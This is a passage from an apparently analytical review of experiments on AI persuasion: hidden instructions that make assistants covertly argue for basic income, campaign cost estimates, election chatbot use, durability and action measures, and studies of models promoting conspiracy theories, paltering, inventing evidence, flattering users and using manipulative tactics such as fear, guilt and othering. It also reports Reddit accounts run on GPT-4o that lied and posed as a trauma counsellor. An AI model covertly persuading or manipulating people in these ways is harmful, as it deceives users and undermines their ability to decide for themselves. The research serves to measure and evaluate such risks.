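The hidden arguments were much shorter. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. This fits the evidence that AI persuades people mainly by making many claims, since an assistant can make very few in one or two sentences.

The stealth effects also had more time to fade, because the overt group answered right after its conversation, while the stealth group might have encountered the argument weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues estimated a complier effect of 0.14, about two-fifths of the overt effect, among people who had an opening to discuss basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey. With a one-week window, the estimate fell to 0.087. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from others.

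Demand effects may have widened the gap too. People in the overt conversation could easily tell that it was meant to persuade them, and some may have changed their answers out of politeness. People who had seen a passing remark about basic income three weeks earlier had little reason to do so.

The researchers also tested whether more exposure produced more persuasion. They replayed each participant's earlier conversations with the hidden instruction switched on, to predict how often the assistant would find an opening to persuade. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they weren't detectably more persuaded. This is weak evidence against an effect of repetition, because if every conversation had moved people equally, the gap between these thirds would have been about 0.03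 standard deviations, too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

An earlier pilot with the same participants suggests that a hidden instruction can work better when the topic does come up. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which was secretly instructed either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. Attitudes in the first group ended 0.17 standard deviations more favourable. The pilot involved a different topic and wasn't preregistered, but its effect was more than twice the 0.068 for basic income, where the instructions were also secret.

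### Starting attitudes

Covert persuasion had about the same estimated effect on people with moderate and extreme views of basic income. The effect fell by an estimated 0.007 standard deviations for each extra point of distance from the midpoint of the scale. The standard error was 0.027, nearly as large as the average effect, so the data are also compatible with a substantial difference in either direction. The overt conversation seemed to work slightly less well on people with more extreme views, but this result wasn't reliable once the researchers left out people who began neutral.

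Distance from the midpoint records only the position of a prior, so the experiment says little about whether firmly held views resist covert persuasion.

Hidden arguments moved opponents of basic income by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters by 0.022, probably because arguments for basic income were easier to work into conversations than arguments against it. Opponents, whom the assistant was supposed to win over, had an average of 3.0 conversations mentioning the topic, compared with 1.8 for supporters, whom it was supposed to turn against the idea. Firmer views among supporters are a less likely explanation, because the overt conversation moved supporters further than opponents, by 0.42 compared with 0.22. In ordinary use, then, a difference between two audiences can come from what each of them heard, even when the chatbot's instructions for the two differ only in the direction of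 persuasion.

### What users noticed

The stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) and more inclined to persuade (by about 0.13) than the control group did. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations each. But they trusted it no less, and they sent about as many messages during the eight weeks. Their lower willingness to keep using it was a stated intention, so it is unknown how many would actually have stopped.

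A company could make its assistant argue harder, but users would probably like that less. Velez and colleagues used the overt instructions to generate second replies to 437 messages that the stealth assistant had answered with a mention of basic income. They scored both replies with a reward model, software trained to predict which replies people prefer. The stealth reply scored higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of those where the overt reply also raised basic income.

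### Limits in both directions

Velez and colleagues think their design made covert persuasion easier than it would usually be. They picked a topic on which views should be easy to change, paid people to keep chatting, and added features that steered conversations towards economics. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the study may have limited persuasion. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers didn't train the models to persuade, although such training can make models considerably more persuasive. A determined company could also feed its chatbot biased sources. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks beforehand, much less time than many people have used a commercial chatbot. They also knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which may have made them more guarded.

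The sample leaned towards Democrats and people interested in politics, and 33% of participants opposed basic income at the start. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks after the study ended because the first effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

### What a persuaded voter costs

A political campaign can't install a hidden instruction in somebody else's chatbot, so it has to pay for people's attention. Chen and colleagues combined exposure, acceptance and cost in one calculation:

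cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of people reached who change their minds

The researchers began with two survey experiments in which Claude models argued for particular policies. In one, the chatbot was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher describing students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. In the other, it was no more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign ads. For their cost estimates, the researchers used an effect of 5 percentage points, roughly what remained five weeks after people had talked to the chatbot or watched the video.

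The researchers then bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model cost another $0.05 per conversation. At 0.05 persuaded voters per conversation, the total of $3.68 works out to $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 to chat brought this down to $53, and recruiting through the survey platform Prolific brought it down to $48.

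For ordinary campaigning, the researchers used the price of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip, which political practitioners put at $50 per thousand views, or $0.05 each. But people pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in a survey that tells them to watch carefully, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain at home. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, which reduces the 5-point effect to 0.05 points. The cost is then $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100 per persuaded voter.

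The comparison of $48–74 with $100 therefore depends on a generous assumption about chatbots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used the chatbot's full survey effect but only a hundredth of the advertisement's. This table shows both costs recalculated with the two effects treated the same way.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | YouTube advertisement | Chatbot advertised on Meta |
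|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement's cost from the bottom row and the chatbot's from the top. Within any single row, the chatbot costs 74 times as much as the advertisement. Comparing them within a row may underestimate chatbots, because someone who chooses to start a conversation is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to begin. But with the median expert's figure for advertisements, even a chatbot that kept its full survey effect would cost about ten times as much per voter. More persuasive models would narrow the gap, but doubling the effect would only reduce the chatbot's cost from $74 to $37.

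Chatbots are also hard to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, less than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement offering payment (73 of 8,253) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would yield about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and yield 21,000 votes if 1% of the effect remained, or 294,000 if 14% did.

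These costs hardly apply to a company that already runs a popular chatbot, because it has the audience and can add an instruction for almost nothing. Its limits are how often users' conversations give it a chance to persuade them and how many users would leave if they noticed.

### How often people discuss elections with chatbots

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed 250,000 US conversations from one week in late September 2026. According to *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026), 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in a broad sense, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations.

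Like elections, other political topics probably make up a small share of conversations with AI. On Velez and colleagues' platform, 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data from April and May by the newsletter Free Systems, ranked politics 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. It put politics at about half a percent of US conversations, using a narrower definition than the one behind Anthropic's figure of 5.75%. Only 3% of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

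Political use rises as elections approach. In states that held primaries in May, the share of political conversations rose by about 20% compared with states that voted later. The general election had a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times September's share.

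A small share of conversations can still involve many people. If someone has 100 conversations before an election and each has a 0.51% chance of being about voting, there is a 40% chance that at least one is. In practice, some people ask repeatedly and most never do, so surveys are a better guide to how many people ask. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. About half of US adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about the 2026 elections.

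These figures give a rough upper estimate of the effect on public opinion. If all of those 8% had an openly persuasive conversation about one ballot measure, and were as easy to move as participants in the overt conversation about basic income, support would shift by 0.08 × 21, or about 1.7 percentage points. That would also require all the major chatbots to push the same side.

### Do experiments overstate the risk?

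Many researchers think survey experiments overstate how much AI persuades people in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues point out that, long before chatbots existed, persuasion experiments found larger effects than appear in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting people's attention is much harder. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that AI beats expert humans in narrow experiments, but places its broader ability to influence people somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's. The main reason is that AI persuasion seems to have had much less real-world impact than professional-level ability would suggest. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, since successful covert persuasion would be hard to see.

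Linch also describes a case in which an experiment may have understated what AI can do. OpenAI hired people to rate arguments like those on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. The raters put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts using GPT-4o on the forum itself, those accounts reached about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Ethics rules would normally forbid this in an experiment, but a swindler wouldn't follow them. However, the two percentiles measure different things, and people on this forum have asked for counterarguments. The case is evidence that experiments can underestimate acceptance, but it doesn't show how rarely people receive such arguments elsewhere.

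Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even a small effect could matter in a close election. Suppose a fifth of voters use a chatbot that secretly favours one side of an evenly split race. The chatbot can win votes only from the half of its users who oppose that side. If it converts one in a hundred of them, 0.1% of all voters switch, which changes the margin by 0.2 percentage points, or 2,000 votes in a million. Some elections are closer than that. But one in a hundred is the experiment's estimate for an easy topic, and the interval around that estimate includes zero.

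Growing use is a more serious concern, particularly where voters know little. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters using AI to research their ballots and even choose candidates. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. These voters probably have weak priors. They also raise the topic themselves, so a biased chatbot could slant its whole answer rather than just slip in a remark. The basic income experiment didn't test this situation. The social media pilot comes closer, and its effect was larger, but its participants were completing a paid task, not seeking help with a decision.

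Campaigns now also start conversations themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI agents to text voters. The agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, and some try to change voters' minds. This overt persuasion doesn't depend on anyone mentioning politics, so Velez and colleagues' low rate of exposure doesn't apply. Exposure depends instead on how many voters reply and keep talking. If replies are as rare as they were for Chen and colleagues' advertisements, a campaign that texts a million people will have fewer than 10,000 real conversations.

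The effect of repeated contact is harder to judge. Over eight weeks, the average person in the stealth group had only 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued the intended side, so the experiment tested one or two brief remarks over a long period rather than steady pressure. A chatbot that slanted its answers on many subjects could reach the same person far more often, though Velez and colleagues reply that this would also give outside auditors more chances to catch it. To learn whether small influences add up, researchers would have to randomly vary how many persuasive conversations people have, for example none, two or twenty, with enough participants to detect effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

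## Which belief changes matter

A persuasive conversation can change someone's answer in a survey and still have no consequences. The person may forget the argument within a week or never have a chance to act on it. They may also have learned something true, in which case the change is a benefit.

Most experiments can't separate these cases because they collect ratings only within minutes of the conversation. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object to treating short-term change in these ratings as the measure of persuasion. They point out that communication researchers also count changes in behaviour and longer-term outcomes, such as whether people keep a revised belief. They want follow-up surveys, interviews and close reading of transcripts alongside randomised trials.

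Wardle and colleagues also argue that a trial can't hold its treatment constant when every conversation is different. This is less of a problem than they suggest, because random assignment still gives the average effect of talking to a particular model with a particular prompt. But the result applies only to that model and prompt, and individual reactions can differ widely from the average.

Four tests would help an evaluator decide how much a measured change matters.

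| Test | Question | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | Is the change still there when the person next uses the belief? | The effect against a control group, weeks or months later |
| Action | Does the person do something they otherwise wouldn't have done? | Signatures, gifts, purchases or votes |
| Truth and reflection | Does the change take the person away from the truth, or from what they would conclude after careful thought? | Movement on claims with known answers, or comparison with a careful process of discussion |
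| Held views | Did the person have a view before anyone asked? | Stability of earlier answers, and beliefs stated in the person's own words |

A belief change can matter without meeting all four tests. Someone who trusts a swindler for ten minutes and transfers their savings suffers serious harm, even if they see through the story that evening. The truth and reflection tests separate harmful changes from beneficial ones, while the other two help determine how much a change matters, whether it is harmful or beneficial.

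### Does it last?

A simple measure of durability is retention, the effect at follow-up divided by the effect right after the conversation. Both figures should come from the same people, because those who answer a second survey may differ from those who don't.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their expert-human trials to answer again. In the three trials that measured attitudes, 2,782 people, just over two-thirds of the participants, did so 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10).

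| | Right after the conversation | At follow-up (95% interval) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans, whose effect was no longer detectable. But the intervals are too wide to show that AI's effects fade more slowly. The humans could have kept between none and about a quarter of their effect, and the AI between 3% and a quarter of its own.

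Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as careless or polite answers, but this argument applies only to the 1.9 points that lasted.

Changes in belief about conspiracy theories have lasted longer. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a conversation with an AI reduced belief in a participant's chosen theory by about 20%, with no decline in the effect two months later. The table compares this result with follow-ups on other subjects, including the *Levers* experiments on political persuasion and the pilot in which Velez and colleagues had an assistant quietly argue that social media benefits mental health.

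| Subject of the conversation | Time to follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Social media and mental health | 3 weeks | 60% |
| UK policy issues, *Levers* | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | about 100% |
| UK policy issues, expert-human trials | 5–10 months | 14% |

The different follow-up intervals can't explain the contrast between policies and conspiracy theories, because the policy effects had shrunk by more than half within a month. One possible reason is that debunking concerns facts. Someone who learns that a favourite piece of evidence is false may rarely see anything that restores their belief in it, whereas people keep hearing arguments about taxes or immigration from both sides. Another is that participants chose the conspiracy theory themselves and so may have thought harder about what they heard. No experiment has yet varied these features separately.

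The two policy results also suggest that fading slows down over time. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months, rather than 14%. Most of the change may disappear within weeks while a small part lasts. This reading is tentative because the studies used different models and issues. A single trial with two or three follow-ups would test it much better.

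How long an effect has to last depends on what the person will use the belief for. A campaign can avoid most of the fading by holding its conversations in the week before an election. The effect of an attempt to erode trust in vaccines would have to last for years, so a rating taken on the same day is almost no guide to whether the attempt would succeed.

### Does it change what people do?

Ratings can also be a poor guide to action. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted someone as having signed only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the campaign. A conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the smaller experiment and 19.7 in the larger one.

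The larger experiment gives some idea of why the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that increased signing most. It compared eight strategies, among them these four:

| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |
| Lead the person through increasingly specific promises | 20.6 |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
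| Choose freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |

Facts about the issue were among the most effective ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures. The smaller experiment found a similar pattern. Instructions to use such facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signing rose by 12 points with the facts and 13 without them. Across conditions, people's sense of how much they had learned strongly predicted the effect on attitudes (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but not the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

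These results suggest that ranking models by how far they move ratings may not correctly rank their effects on what people do. They don't establish that attitudes and actions are unrelated. All eight strategies raised signing by between 16 and 24 points, and with about 1,000 people per strategy, each signing rate has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. That much noise in such a narrow range would make any real correlation look weaker.

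The charity trial directly compared the effects of AI and humans on action. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI raised 14.7 pence more from each £1 bonus than professional canvassers did (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave about 13 pence more. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. So information can prompt action, at least when it concerns the results of acting and not just the merits of the cause.

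About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision, and the difference between them was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. One conversation apparently didn't create a lasting habit of giving. But the charity had already received the first donation, and later changes in participants' attitudes couldn't undo it. How long persuasion lasts matters much less for actions that people take once and can't easily reverse.

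Signing a petition takes little effort, and giving away part of a small bonus costs little. The experiments can't show whether a conversation would have a similar effect on a vote, a vaccination or a large transfer of money.

### Does it move people away from the truth?

A conversation that persuades people of something false is worse than one that corrects an error, even if both move belief ratings by 12 points. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared the two in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, and software randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the correct direction of belief change was clear in nearly every case.

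The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The last column of this table shows the AI's success at debunking theories minus its success at promoting them, a simple measure of how much the AI's persuasion favours the truth.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief raised when promoting | Belief lowered when debunking | Advantage for debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | −1.5 |
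| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 1.0 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 6.4 |

The first two versions were about equally good at misleading people and at correcting them. Instructing the model to be accurate cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left debunking almost as effective as before. If an evaluation averaged the two directions, the standard model would score 12.4 and the accurate one 7.8, which would show only that the accurate one was less persuasive.

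These are raw changes, since the experiments had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues relied on earlier studies in which the beliefs of such groups hardly changed. Participants also started at about 55 on average, so regression to the mean should be much smaller than among committed believers.

The accuracy instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the AI promoted the theory but was only 64% as effective as the standard model, which implies that belief rose by about 7.6 points. Of the overall reduction of 7.4 points, about 4.3 therefore came from weaker arguments and the other 3.1 from the conversations without promotion.

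Belief still rose by a substantial 7.6 points when the AI mostly kept to accurate claims. Costello and colleagues think the AI was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. It could stress suspicious facts, leave out their context or pair two true claims to imply a false one. Belief rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations where the claims were most accurate. For this test, an evaluator therefore has to check whether the conclusion people reached is true, as well as checking individual claims.

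The fourth experiment tested four newer models with their usual safeguards and gave them permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. An operator who wants to mislead people can leave an accuracy instruction out of the prompt, so a safeguard trained into the model offers more protection.

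Other measures showed some advantage for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI debunked their theory, compared with 7% when the AI promoted it. When a second conversation rebutted the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. But these corrections came immediately and addressed the exact claims the person had heard. People misled by a chatbot in ordinary life would rarely get such precise corrections.

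The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people willing to post in support of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by at most 8.8 points, which could be due to chance, even though the two kinds of conversation had changed beliefs by similar amounts. People may be reluctant to publicly repeat something they suspect is false. If so, false beliefs from a chatbot may spread less than the ratings suggest, though people can still act on them in private.

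### Would people conclude it on reflection?

Many political questions, such as whether a country should raise taxes, depend partly on values, so no fact-checker can supply the right answer. An evaluator could instead ask whether the AI moved people towards the view they would hold if they had time, balanced information and a chance to hear objections.

*DeliberationBench* uses Deliberative Polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, as a stand-in for that view. In these polls, a random sample of citizens first answers policy questions. They then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the policy questions again. The benchmark uses the changes in average opinion from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, covering 65 proposals on chatbots, elections, energy, taxes and benefits.

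For the comparison, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A quarter talked about travel and formed the control group. The others discussed one of the policy topics with the model, which acted as a discussion partner rather than an advocate for either side. Opinions on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, both for US politics (p = 0.02) and for chatbot policy (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects.

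This is encouraging evidence about how chatbots influence people when nobody tells them to persuade. But the comparison has several weaknesses as a standard for judging influence.

The correlation between a chatbot's effects on opinion and those of deliberation is unaffected by a constant push in one direction. Suppose deliberation changes average support for four proposals by −1, 0, 1 and 2 points, and a chatbot changes it by 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is perfect, even though the chatbot leaves support for every proposal 2 points higher than deliberation does and raises support for one that deliberation lowers. The correlation could also be perfect if a chatbot moved people ten times as far as deliberation. A better measure would use the distance between the two changes on each proposal.

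The measure would also barely change if a chatbot misled people about only one of the 65 proposals, perhaps one that affected its maker's profits. *DeliberationBench* recommends examining large differences one by one, especially those that benefit the company behind the model.

Average opinions can match while the spread of opinion changes in opposite directions. In the original polls, the standard deviation of answers fell by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 and the party gap didn't noticeably change. The rise wasn't clearly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so it is only weak evidence that chatbots drive people apart, but there was no sign that they bring people together as deliberation does. The researchers suspect this is because a chatbot may flatter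 users by telling them what they want to hear. A simpler possibility is that a private conversation includes nobody from the other side.

Deliberation is also an imperfect guide to what people would believe on reflection. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and opinions from 2019 may be out of date. A chatbot might inform people better than a poll did, and the benchmark would penalize it for the difference. For these reasons, the researchers advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

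The experiment's most important gap is that it included no model instructed to mislead, so we can't tell from it whether a manipulative chatbot would score worse than an honest one. Until someone runs that comparison, the benchmark is better suited to finding suspicious belief changes than to certifying that changes are harmless.

Another approach is to tell people how the AI influenced them and see whether the change in belief survives. The warnings about manipulation that Orchinik and Rand tested come close to this. But a change that disappears after a warning isn't necessarily one the person would have rejected on reflection. The warnings of political bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested made ChatGPT less persuasive even though it was correcting misconceptions.

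### Did people hold the view before anyone asked?

Survey participants usually answer a question even if they have never thought about it. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he examined survey answers that the same Americans gave to the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found that many changed with no obvious pattern.

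Converse compared answers over different intervals to distinguish gradual changes of mind from answers made up on the spot. If everyone's views drift steadily and answers two years apart correlate at 0.3, answers four years apart should correlate at about 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. If instead 30% of people have fixed views and the rest answer at random each time, the correlation should be about 0.3 over any interval. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the correlation was about the same over four years as over two. This fits a small group with fixed views and a large group with no views.

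Other political scientists disputed this reading. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions, which produce erratic answers even from people who do have views. Averaging answers to several questions on the same issue reduces this problem, and the expert-human trials averaged answers to three questions.

Non-attitudes could make an AI look very persuasive for a short time. Someone with no opinion may answer by drawing on whatever they heard last, which in a trial is the AI's case. Months later, they have forgotten it and make up a new answer. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial, 40% of participants have real views and move 5 points permanently, while 60% have none and move 18 points temporarily. The average effect is 12.8 points on the day and 2 points later. These averages are close to the results of the expert-human trials, although many other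 combinations of numbers would fit equally well.

Researchers can avoid some of this by letting participants state a belief in their own words. In the 2024 conspiracy study, people described a theory they believed and their reasons for it. The researchers gave the AI this text and the person's rating, and instructed it to persuade them "based on their own reasoning". In the expert-human trials, by contrast, the debaters chose the ten policy stances, so some participants may never have considered the stance they had to rate.

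A participant who writes down a belief knows the subject but may not be sure of the belief. When Costello and colleagues compared promotion with debunking, they asked participants to name theories they were uncertain about, so participants chose real subjects on which they had weak priors. Free-text answers are also harder to compare, because each person discusses something different. DiGiuseppe and Robison's method is a compromise, in which each participant discussed a misconception they held from a fixed list.

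Beliefs that people hold of their own accord don't seem especially hard to change. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction in belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of AI conversations about conspiracy theories. Their own overt conversation about basic income, on which few Americans are likely to have firm views, had an effect of 0.36. The comparison is rough because trials of conspiracy beliefs often select people who agree with a theory. Beliefs vary less in such a group, so the same change in points gives a larger effect in standard deviations.

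Wardle and colleagues read the transcripts of the 2024 conspiracy study and found that resistance to the chatbot was central among the participants most invested in a theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive or too trusting of official sources. Others were angry, and one wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations may strengthen the beliefs they were meant to weaken, or make people more hostile to AI in general.

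Angry messages don't establish that a belief grew stronger. To find out, researchers could compare the share of people whose belief rose after the debunking conversation with the share in a control group, and ask both groups again some months later. Wardle and colleagues also suggest asking people before the conversation what they think the chatbot knows and whose interests it serves. Their answers might predict who will resist.

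Opinions that people form on the spot can still have consequences, as when a voter first hears of a ballot measure while filling in the ballot. Evaluators should therefore keep changes in these opinions in their results, but report them separately from changes in settled views. To distinguish the two, they could ask the same questions twice before the conversation, a week or two apart, with "no opinion" as a possible answer. The persuasive effect among people who stated similar opinions both times would come closer to measuring how well an AI changes settled views.

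## What current benchmarks and safety thresholds measure

Few evaluations distinguish changes in settled views from changes in answers that people made up on the spot, and most of those in use also don't measure whether the changes last or whether people act on them. Google DeepMind's manipulation study, by Akbulut and colleagues, goes further than most in measuring what people do. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses a smaller version of the study to help decide whether new models are safe to release.

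### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias. They argue that the attempt itself is harmful because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide, and that a successful attempt may also leave the person worse off. The study therefore measures both how often the AI tries to manipulate people and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour.

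The researchers ran nine experiments with 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. They randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the same model had a hidden goal but no instructions about tactics, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
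- **Flip cards:** participants read short arguments for one side and didn't talk to an AI.

After the conversation or the cards, participants rated the topic again and then had two chances to act on their view. The table gives the US amounts.

| Subject | What people rated | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy | Sign an anonymous petition | Donate part of a $3 bonus to a civic group |
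| Finance | How to split $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one | Ask to see a financial adviser | Invest a $1 bonus according to the chosen split |
| Health | Preference between two food supplements | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

The civic groups, funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

On policy and finance, both versions of the AI flipped and strengthened beliefs more often than the cards did. In health, only the explicitly steered version flipped more beliefs. The effects on behaviour were weaker, and the AI clearly increased only two of the six actions in the table, signing petitions and investing the bonus. The investment result is hard to interpret because the bonus went into whatever split the person had chosen. A long discussion of the funds may have made people more confident in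 their own plan without bringing them closer to the AI's.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but they measured its success against cards that differed between topics. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive. If an AI flipped 30% of people in both topics, while the cards flipped 15% in finance and 25% in health, the odds ratio would be 2.4 in finance and 1.3 in health, even though the AI did equally well in both. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the difference.

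Participants' priors also differed by topic. Nobody could have had a firm view of an invented fund or supplement, but many participants had probably heard arguments about their country's farm subsidies or taxes. Weak priors might help explain the large effects in finance, but they can't explain the small effects in health.

Beliefs and actions also varied by country on every measure. Participants in India, for instance, were more willing to act on health and policy, although their beliefs strengthened less often. These comparisons pooled people across conditions, so they show how often people in each country changed their minds or acted, not how much the AI contributed. A country where people readily sign petitions would score high even if the AI had no effect there.

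### Counting manipulative tactics

To measure attempts at manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every AI reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. These included appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and "othering" (portraying a group of people as alien or bad). At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where the AI had only a goal to pursue.

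In conversations about policy, the two versions of the AI had similar effects on beliefs and actions, even though one used these tactics more than three times as often. Explicit steering worked better at strengthening beliefs about investments and at flipping preferences between supplements, but the researchers didn't count tactics in those conversations.

People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it used othering or tried to make them doubt their surroundings. These correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison between the two versions, because the AI may have chosen its tactics in response to the person. If it used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, guilt would look ineffective even if it helped a little.

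A developer therefore can't substitute a count of manipulative replies, which is easy to produce, for a trial with people. The count is still useful for detecting failed attempts at manipulation and for comparing how models behave when nobody asks them to manipulate.

### Ranking the models

Chen and colleagues compared seven models from four companies in two experiments on Americans, one in August 2025 with 12,988 participants and one that November with 6,157. The first experiment also included campaign advertisements as a benchmark. On tuition for illegal immigrants, the AI models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. On the minimum wage, the AI models raised support by an average of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the advertisement. The minimum wage advertisement figure comes from reweighted data from the earlier experiment.

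In the reported ranking, Anthropic's Claude models came first, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models were in the middle, and xAI's Grok was last. The order was the same for both issues in the second experiment and nearly the same in the first. On the minimum wage in the second experiment, Claude's effect was 16.7 points and Grok's was 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4, so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

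The ranking changed with the prompt. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the instruction that had worked best in the *Levers* study, which was to concentrate on facts and evidence. This table shows the effect of each in percentage points.

| Experiment and model | Plain instruction | Facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August: Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
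| August: GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| August: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| August: Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| November: GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| November: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| November: Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| November: Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

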